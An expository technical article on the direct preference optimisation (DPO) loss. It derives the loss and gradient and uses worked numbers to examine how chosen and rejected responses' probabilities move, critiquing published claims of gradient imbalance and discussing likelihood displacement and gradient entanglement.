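# How preference losses weight chosen and rejected responses

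## The DPO loss and the two halves of its gradient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one that a human or AI judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well under it. DPO skips both steps, and developers adopted it quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

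Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. In practice, much of the change goes into lowering the rejected response, and researchers have proposed many losses that weight the two sides differently. Understanding what those losses change requires the original DPO formula and its derivative.

### Pairs, policies and log-ratios

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ (the chosen response) and a rejected response $y_r$. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy is compared with the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate example answers.

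A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

These sums are large negative numbers even for good answers. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. The log-ratio is more useful. It is the log of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means the response has become about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and −8 means it has become about 3,000 times less likely. Over 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −8 corresponds to an average drop of about 4% in each token's probability.

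### The loss and where it comes from

For a single pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta h_c-\beta h_r$$

Here $h_c$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response, $\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$, and $h_r$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The margin is $m$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks. The logistic function, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset.

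The formula follows from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the policy and the reference model. The exact solution is a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the probability that one response beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Both responses share a prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms, which are infeasible to compute, cancel. This gives the probability of the observed preference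 in terms of the policy alone, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss.

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios. At 0.5, their setting for summarisation, it requires a gap of 2. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further before the loss flattens out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims the opposite, that a large $\beta$ makes the policy move aggressively, but this contradicts the arithmetic. It also conflicts with the results of Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) in *GAW-PO*, where standard DPO degraded sharply as $\beta$ decreased.

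### Deriving the gradient

The gradient is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest; training steps the other way. The chain rule gives it in two stages. First differentiate the loss with respect to the margin, using $\sigma'(m)=\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ and $1-\sigma(m)=\sigma(-m)$:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}=-\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)}=-\sigma(-m)$$

Then differentiate the margin with respect to the parameters. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out:

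$$\nabla_\theta m=\beta\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\right]$$

Multiplying the two results gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\right]$$

The factor in front, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, is the shared weight. It is a single number for each pair, and both halves of the bracket carry it. The halves differ in sign, but at no point in training does the formula multiply the rejected half by more than the chosen half. (Anyone who checks this against the appendix of the original DPO paper will find the two responses swapped inside the logistic function, which would make the weight grow with the margin. The main text has it right, and so does Lambert's derivation.)

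The chosen half is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, scaled by the shared weight. The rejected half is the same kind of gradient on the rejected response, with the sign reversed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) models it as ordinary gradient descent with a negative learning rate. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the shared weight multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses. A rejected solution to a maths problem may contain plenty of correct arithmetic, and DPO lowers the probability of that arithmetic along with the mistake. Dutulescu and colleagues set out to fix this defect.

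The shared weight affects the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without any weight. On prompts asking for summaries of Reddit posts, this model produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected likelihood. The published evidence is thin, consisting of two sample outputs and a remark that the responses were generally meaningless. The explanation is still plausible, because the baseline has equal multipliers, as DPO does, but nothing ever shrinks them.

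The weight depends on the policy, and that brings in one more definition. Many losses multiply a log-probability by some quantity computed from the model and instruct the software to treat that quantity as a constant when differentiating. The instruction is a stop-gradient, and the command for it in the programming library PyTorch is `detach`. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define it as an operation that leaves a value unchanged when the program computes the loss and returns a gradient of zero when the program differentiates it. Writing the operation as $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$, the expression

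$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\!\left[\beta\sigma(-m)\right]\left(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\right)$$

has exactly the gradient of DPO, although its value is a different number altogether. DPO itself needs no stop-gradient. Where a loss does use one, the update is in general not the gradient of the loss as written, and Shen and colleagues warn that it may not be the gradient of any objective, in which case training can circle without making progress.

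### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and partway through training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −8. The margin is $0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-8)=1.0$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.313$. The shared weight is $0.1\times\sigma(-1)\approx 0.1\times 0.269=0.0269$. The update adds the gradient of the chosen log-probability and subtracts the gradient of the rejected one, each multiplied by 0.0269 and the learning rate.

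The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero at first. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair therefore starts with a margin of zero and a weight of $\sigma(-m)=1/2$. The weight falls as the margin grows, because its derivative with respect to $m$, $-\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, is always negative.

| Margin | Gap between log-ratios (β = 0.1) | Loss | Shared weight |
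|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.0731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.0269 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.0119 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly get the largest updates, and pairs that it already separates widely get very small ones. The weight never reaches zero, so a correctly ranked pair still gets a small push at every step, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one.

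### What the margin leaves open

Subtracting 5 from both log-ratios in the example moves the chosen response from +2 to −3 and the rejected one from −8 to −13. The margin is still $-0.3+1.3=1.0$, so the loss is still 0.313 and the shared weight still 0.0269. But the chosen response has gone from 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model to about a twentieth as likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the DPO loss's inability to distinguish these two situations likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the gap between the log-ratios is wide enough, the shared weight approaches zero whatever the absolute probabilities are, so if the chosen response has become less likely by then, the gradient does not strongly raise its probability again.

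Chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely in real training runs. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. That of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, which made them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, which still widened by 14.45.

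Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin grows. Formally, displacement has occurred if both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses are lower after training than before. They call it benign when the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They observed both kinds in experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers. As Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. As OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose.

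The freedom comes from finite data more than from the idea behind the loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the policy at which the loss, taken over full distributions of responses, has zero gradient. It is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that chosen and rejected responses come from. The two sides enter this solution symmetrically, and it fixes every probability. A real dataset holds perhaps one pair per prompt out of an astronomically large set of possible answers. Guo and colleagues reach a matching diagnosis by splitting the loss into a term that rewards or penalises each response separately and a regulariser that holds the policy near the reference model. When the regulariser covers all possible responses, it pins down absolute probabilities. When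 training estimates it from the labelled pairs alone, as DPO in effect does, it constrains only the gap within each pair.

### How one token's probability moves the others

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the chosen and rejected responses lose must go somewhere. At each position in the text the network outputs a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

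$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability of token $k$ is therefore $z_k$ minus the logarithm of that total. Differentiating the two terms, as *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does in a few lines, gives

$$\frac{\partial\log p_k}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf{1}[j=k]-p_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the token itself and 0 for all the others. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient of the second token's log-probability is (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1): raising that token means lifting its own logit and lowering the other two in proportion to their current probabilities. The entries sum to zero, and they always do, as *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) shows, so there is no way to follow this gradient for one token and leave all the others alone.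 To suppress a token, reverse every sign.

The less probable a token is, the more its gradient changes the logits. The absolute values in the gradient add up to $2(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the token's probability, so the sum is 0.02 for a token at 0.99 and 1.98 for a token at 0.01. Dutulescu and colleagues use this formula to rescale their token gradients.

So it matters where the responses came from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training, which judges then label; off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as a fixed public dataset or a different model. An answer in another model's style may contain many tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 found in 2024 that part of the data should come from the model itself. In 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a very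 small one, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. Even on-policy data become outdated as training changes the model, so online versions of DPO sample fresh responses during training.

### Equal multipliers, unequal results

Suppose a response is a single token, the three possible tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is chosen and the third rejected. By the softmax derivative, the chosen half contributes (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) to the update of the logits. The gradient for the rejected token is (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), and subtracting it adds (+0.7, +0.2, −0.9). The total is (0, +1, −1), so the update raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves the first unchanged. If training could set the logits directly, the chosen token's probability would always rise. In Razin and colleagues' one-token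 experiments it collapsed, so the cause there must lie in the network that produces the logits, where a change made for one token also alters the logits of others. In longer responses, the two halves no longer cancel in this way after the first differing token, because they act on different contexts.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) rewrite $\nabla\log\pi$ as $\nabla\pi/\pi$ and conclude that updates grow stronger for responses that are already improbable. The rewriting alone does not establish this, since $\nabla\pi$ contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels the denominator. The chosen and rejected terms also share the same weight at every step, so the weight does not by itself explain why the rejected responses in Mouiche and Bahi's run lost 26 log units while the chosen responses gained nothing.

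## What it means for the two sides to be balanced

Several papers argue that DPO is still unbalanced because of the loss itself. The best-known argument is in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Its algebra is correct, but its conclusion also depends on what a larger derivative means, which varies with the quantity one differentiates by.

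### The argument from probability ratios

Feng and colleagues drop the logarithm from each log-ratio and work with the plain ratio of probabilities, $x_1$ for the chosen response and $x_2$ for the rejected one. In these variables the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss, since $\sigma(\beta\log x_1-\beta\log x_2)$ simplifies to that fraction. One minus the fraction is $\sigma(-m)$, and the derivatives come out as

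$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{x_1},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{x_2}$$

Apart from its sign, each derivative is the shared weight divided by the response's own ratio, and when one divides the first by the second the weight cancels:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right|=\frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

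From here the argument goes:

1. The derivatives on the chosen and rejected sides stand as $x_2$ to $x_1$.
2. Training pushes $x_1$ above 1 and $x_2$ below 1, so the derivative on the rejected side is the larger.
3. The quantity with the larger derivative changes faster.
4. So DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones.

Feng and colleagues use this to explain the common complaint that models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad answers without learning to give good ones. They ran no experiments and left validation to future work.

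Their claim that $x_2/x_1$ is below 1 for any preference pair is too strong. Both ratios equal 1 at the first step, and $x_2$ is larger for a pair with a negative margin. Also, $x_1$ doesn't have to exceed 1, since chosen responses often become less likely during training. The claim is easy to repair, because the argument only needs $x_2<x_1$, which is equivalent to a positive margin. The step from a larger derivative to a faster change is harder to defend, and later papers mostly repeat it without comment. For instance, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) copy the two derivatives in *SGDPO* and infer that the rejected side is updated faster.

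Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *3D-Properties* by differentiating with respect to the two probabilities instead of the ratios. The ratio of the chosen derivative to the rejected one then equals, in magnitude, the rejected probability divided by the chosen probability. If $\beta$ is below 1 and the rejected probability goes to zero, the derivative on the chosen side vanishes and the one on the rejected side grows without bound. They conclude that DPO degenerates into only suppressing the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue from the logarithm's steepness near zero and warn of unbounded updates.

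### The gradient field, region by region

Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of the two responses. They then plot the direction and size of steepest descent at each point of a square, with the chosen probability on the horizontal axis and the rejected probability on the vertical axis.

In the top left, where the model strongly favours the rejected response, Feng and colleagues read the field as raising the chosen probability quickly and hardly changing the rejected one. In the top right, where both probabilities are high, both move in the right direction but slowly, and they warn that training may get stuck at a saddle point. Along the bottom, where the rejected response is already improbable, the field lowers its probability quickly and hardly changes the chosen one. They think these differences explain why DPO works badly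 after poor supervised fine-tuning, since the starting model determines where on the square training begins.

Putting numbers into their formulas, with $\beta=0.1$, confirms part of this.

| Region | Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Size of derivative, chosen | Size of derivative, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| Centre | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
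| Bottom right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Bottom left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two sides are equal in the bottom left, so the claim about the bottom of the square holds only where the chosen response is clearly more probable than the rejected one. No pair of responses can fall in the top right corner, because two different answers to one prompt cannot both have a probability of 0.9. The loss has no saddle point in these variables, because neither derivative is ever zero while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive and finite. Small gradients there would only slow progress.

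### A definition of balance, and the comparison with PPO

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the idea into a definition. They call a preference loss balanced if, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right]=0$$

The two derivatives have opposite signs, so they sum to zero when their magnitudes are equal. The paper calls the loss positively imbalanced if the chosen side's derivative is larger in magnitude, and negatively imbalanced if the rejected side's is. It states as a corollary that DPO is negatively imbalanced.

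That follows only where the chosen response has the higher absolute probability, which for whole responses depends heavily on length. If a chosen answer has 200 tokens and a rejected answer has 100, each token with probability one half, the rejected answer is $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as probable, and the derivative on the chosen side is larger by the same factor. By this definition, DPO is extremely positively imbalanced on that pair. Feng and colleagues' ratio for the same pair is exactly 1 at the start of training, so the two measures of imbalance can disagree greatly about the same gradient.

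Ma and colleagues contrast DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. PPO needs a separately trained reward model, whose loss is $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Ma and colleagues call this loss balanced because its derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal in size. Yan and colleagues make the same comparison and also conclude that training a reward model avoids DPO's defect.

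But the comparison differentiates the reward model's loss by rewards and the DPO loss by probabilities. DPO's rewards are $\beta$ times each log-ratio, and the derivatives of its loss by those rewards are $-\sigma(-m)$ and $+\sigma(-m)$, which are equal in size, as they are for the reward model. Changing variables can also make the reward model look unbalanced. If it scores the chosen response 3 and the rejected response 1, differentiating its loss by $e^{r}$ instead of $r$ makes the derivative on the rejected side $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as large as the one on the chosen side. This difference comes from the choice of variable and is not evidence that the reward model gives too little weight to chosen responses.

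In the second stage of PPO, the policy learns from the reward model. Ma and colleagues differentiate this stage's objective with respect to the probability of a response and get $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta$. With a good reward model, this derivative is larger for better responses, so they call the stage positively imbalanced, using the term in a broader sense. That label is fair early in training. But at the optimum of the RLHF objective, $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same constant for every response, so the difference in the derivative between better and worse responses disappears as the policy converges.

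In the more useful part of their paper, they model how probabilities move. They give each whole response $i$ its own logit $s_i$, apply a softmax over all possible responses, and make two assumptions about how the logits depend on the network's parameters. The first is that the gradients of all the logits have about the same length, which they assume for simplicity. The second is that the gradients of different logits are nearly orthogonal, so a change that raises one logit barely changes the others. They support this by noting that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. They also measured the average correlation and found it slightly negative.

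Under the paper's assumptions, a DPO step raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and the change in any response's probability is proportional to that probability. The second result implies that the more probable response of a pair tends to change more in probability. This is in tension with the paper's main claim, that DPO neglects the chosen response precisely when it is the more probable one.

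The paper's other results are also weaker than its headline claim. In its simulation, a model and a set of preferences are two bell curves over 100 numbered responses. DPO and a loss weighted as in PPO behaved differently when the training pairs were drawn uniformly from all responses, but alike when the pairs came from the model's own distribution. The paper's introduction attributes the overrating of responses absent from the training data to the imbalance, but a later theorem gives conditions under which DPO overrates them less than a balanced loss does.

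### One step on the logits

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) designed a loss to remove the imbalance in *AdaDPO*. In their example, a policy after some training assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected response 0.02, while the reference model gives both the same probability. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to probability is then five times larger in magnitude for the rejected response. They concede that DPO is balanced by construction with respect to log-probabilities, and say the asymmetry in probability space reflects the different rates at which the two probabilities change during training.

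None of these papers fully works through such an example, so the following calculation is not theirs. It uses Ma and colleagues' model, a softmax over whole responses. As in the earlier example with three tokens, a small update raises the chosen logit by $c$, lowers the rejected logit by $c$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the logarithm of the softmax total rises by $0.10c-0.02c=0.08c$, which is subtracted from every log-probability. The chosen log-probability therefore rises by $c-0.08c=0.92c$, and the rejected one falls by $c+0.08c=1.08c$. A small change in a probability is the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the chosen probability rises by $0.10\times0.92c=0.092c$ and the rejected one falls by $0.02\times1.08c=0.0216c$.

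| Quantity | Chosen (0.10) | Rejected (0.02) | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of loss by probability, per unit of shared weight | −10 | +50 | rejected, 5 times |
| Derivative by log-probability, per unit of shared weight | −1 | +1 | equal |
| Derivative by logit, per unit of shared weight | −1 | +1 | equal |
| Change in log-probability after the step | +0.92c | −1.08c | rejected, 1.2 times |
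| Change in probability after the step | +0.092c | −0.0216c | chosen, 4.3 times |

The chosen probability moves over four times as far as the rejected one, although the derivatives by probability would suggest a fifth as far. It can rise by more than the rejected probability falls because the other responses, which have a total probability of 0.88, lose $0.0704c$ in total. In this model, the larger of the pair's two probabilities always moves further, as long as some probability lies outside the pair. The derivative by probability is always larger for the less probable response, so using it to predict which probability will move more always gives the wrong answer.

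Training changes probabilities indirectly, by changing parameters, which change the logits. A given change in logits moves the probability of an improbable response only slightly, which offsets the large $1/\pi$ factor that the logarithm gives it. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives this cancellation for single tokens in a reinforcement learning loss, where the same algebra applies. Multiplying $1/\pi$ by the $\pi(1-\pi)$ that comes from the softmax leaves $1-\pi$. This is $50\times0.0196=0.98$ for a probability of 0.02 and $10\times0.09=0.90$ for 0.10, so the fivefold difference in $1/\pi$ shrinks to about 9%.

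This also explains why parameter updates don't become unbounded. In the GPT-2 runs of *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), rejected responses had an average log-probability of about −259 after one epoch. A response at that value has a probability of around $10^{-112}$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability is enormous. If parameter updates grew with this derivative, every run would fail at its first step. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about the parameters by writing the gradient as $\nabla\pi/\pi$ and letting the denominator go to zero, but the numerator shrinks along with it, as it did in Houliston and colleagues' version.

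The sizes of gradients generally depend on the choice of variables. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives an example from attention heads. Multiplying one set of weights in a head by a constant and dividing a matching set by the same constant leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it divides the gradients on the first set by that constant and multiplies the gradients on the second set by it. Pruning two such equivalent versions of a text classifier by gradient size left one with 95% accuracy and the other with 51%.

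The chosen and rejected coefficients are the multipliers that a loss places on the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient. Both are 1 in DPO, once the shared weight is taken out. Chen and colleagues show that the derivatives with respect to the two probabilities are equal only if the coefficients are in the same ratio as the probabilities, which is 5 to 1 for this pair. A loss that is balanced in Ma and colleagues' sense would use coefficients in that ratio. If the step is repeated with them, and the remaining 0.88 is spread thinly over very many responses, the chosen probability rises by about $0.42c$ and the rejected one falls by about $0.03c$, a ratio of 14 to 1. Such a loss may well train better models, which experiments would have to test, but "balanced" is an odd name for it because it heavily favours the chosen side.

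### What the ratio shows, and what can be said for it

Feng and colleagues' ratio measures how sensitive the loss is to each probability. Lowering the rejected probability from 0.020 to 0.019 widens the margin about five times as much as raising the chosen one from 0.100 to 0.101. That is a true statement about the loss. It does not say which of the two changes a training step will produce, or how far either probability will have moved by the end of training. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, make a related complaint, that the gradient-field analysis never quantifies the changes in probability, and they supply the missing formula. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters and $\eta$ for the learning rate. After one small step of gradient descent,

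$$\Delta\pi_c\approx\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\pi_c\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right),\qquad \Delta\pi_r\approx-\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\pi_r\left(\lVert g_r\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right)$$

The probabilities are multipliers here, whereas they were divisors in the derivative ratio. Dividing each change by its probability gives the change in log-probability. It then follows algebraically that the rejected log-probability falls by more than the chosen one rises exactly when $g_r$ is longer than $g_c$, whatever the ratio $x_2/x_1$.

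Even with the right formula, it is easy to confuse log-probabilities with plain probabilities. Jian and colleagues claim that a step always improves the chosen probability relative to the rejected one, in plain probabilities. This is true for log-probabilities, where the gap grows in proportion to $\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$, but it can fail for plain probabilities. Suppose the two gradients point the same way, $g_r$ is twice as long as $g_c$, and we keep the chosen and rejected probabilities at 0.10 and 0.02. Up to a common factor, the chosen probability then falls by 0.10 and the rejected one by 0.04.

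One good reply still open to a defender of Feng and colleagues is that the loss is easier to reduce on the rejected side. Cho and colleagues point out that driving the rejected probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected. With the rejected response held at 0.1, the chosen one can rise to 0.9 at most, and at $\beta=0.1$ that lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.653. Lowering the rejected probability has no such limit. The same asymmetry holds for log-probabilities, which cannot rise above zero but can fall indefinitely. It matters most for short answers. A chosen answer of 200 tokens with a log-probability of −139 is far from the upper limit, since it can gain 139 log units, enough for a margin of 13.9 at the same $\beta$.

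A better reply is that the two halves of the gradient act on the same logits throughout only if a whole response is treated as one item in a softmax. In a real model, they share logits only up to the first token on which the two responses differ, and after that token each half acts on its own softmax. Suppose that a chosen token has a probability of 0.9 in its context, a rejected token has 0.2 in its own, and each context allows only one alternative. If the logits in the two contexts could move independently, a step of size $c$ would raise the chosen token's probability by $0.018c$ and lower the rejected token's by $0.256c$, about 14 times as much. Feng and colleagues' conclusion is right in this case. The cause is the factor $1-\pi$, which is small for a token that the model already expects, and the size of the effect again differs from the ratio of the derivatives, which is 4.5. The rejected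 side can therefore dominate even without the effect of the logarithm's steepness, but whether it does depends on how probable the tokens on each side are.

Defenders can also point to measurements, because rejected responses usually lose probability faster than chosen ones gain it. Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses each, and found that the derivative with respect to the rejected probability grew sharply as that probability approached zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the derivative contains the factor $1/\pi$ and would grow sharply in any run where rejected responses became improbable, whatever the reason. The probabilities themselves are better evidence. In the same network, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* followed 100 pairs for 1,000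 epochs, and the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for chosen responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones.

If a softmax has an independent logit for each whole response, the chosen log-probability cannot fall. In the calculation above, it changes by $c(1-\pi_c+\pi_r)$, which is positive whatever the two probabilities are. For it to fall, $g_c\cdot g_r$ in Jian and colleagues' formula must exceed $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, which requires the gradients of the two responses to overlap heavily. Ma and colleagues assumed no such overlap.

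## Why rejected responses dominate in trained networks

### A ceiling for the chosen response and no floor for the rejected one

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, but it has no lower bound. The chosen response's contribution to the margin, $\beta h_c$, therefore cannot exceed $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$, while the rejected response's contribution, $-\beta h_r$, has no maximum. The DPO loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, however large the margin already is, so a run that continues for long enough must make nearly all its later progress by making rejected responses less likely.

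In the small network that Yan and colleagues trained, the chosen and rejected responses all started with a probability of 0.12. A chosen response could therefore gain at most 2.1 log units, which adds 0.21 to the margin at $\beta=0.1$. Over 2,000 epochs, the rejected responses became less likely by more than thirty orders of magnitude, or about 70 log units, which is enough to add 7 to the margin.

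Full-length responses have more headroom, as the earlier 200-token example showed. In real responses, most of the headroom is in the few tokens with low probability, since a token with a probability of 0.99 can gain only 0.01 log units.

If the lack of an upper limit on the margin makes response probabilities fall further, they should fall less under a loss that has a limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has one because it penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiments on Pythia-410M, rejected responses fell by 9.43 log units under IPO and 26.35 under DPO, while chosen responses fell by 0.95 and 11.90. The open-ended margin therefore probably explains much of the fall. It cannot be the whole cause, because chosen responses still fell under IPO, and a limit on the margin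 restricts how far they can rise but does not push them down. Razin and colleagues also found falls much like DPO's when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO.

### Gradient entanglement

The same parameters produce both responses, so a change made for one also moves the other. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ again for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. One DPO step changes the parameters by $C(g_c-g_r)$, where $C=\eta\beta\sigma(-m)$ is the learning rate times the shared weight. A small change in parameters alters a log-probability by approximately the inner product of that change with the log-probability's own gradient. This yields Jian and colleagues' formula, here in log-probabilities:

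$$\Delta\log\pi_c\approx C\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_r\approx C\left(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

Each response's change in log-probability depends on the other's gradient, which *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient entanglement. The chosen log-probability rises only if the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, and the rejected one falls only if it is smaller than $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$.

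Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by $4-5=-1$ and the rejected one by $5-9=-4$. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 3.

| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change in gap |
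|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap grows in every row, as it always does for log-probabilities. The inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the response with the longer gradient always moves in the intended direction. If that is the rejected response, it always falls, while the chosen response may rise or fall.

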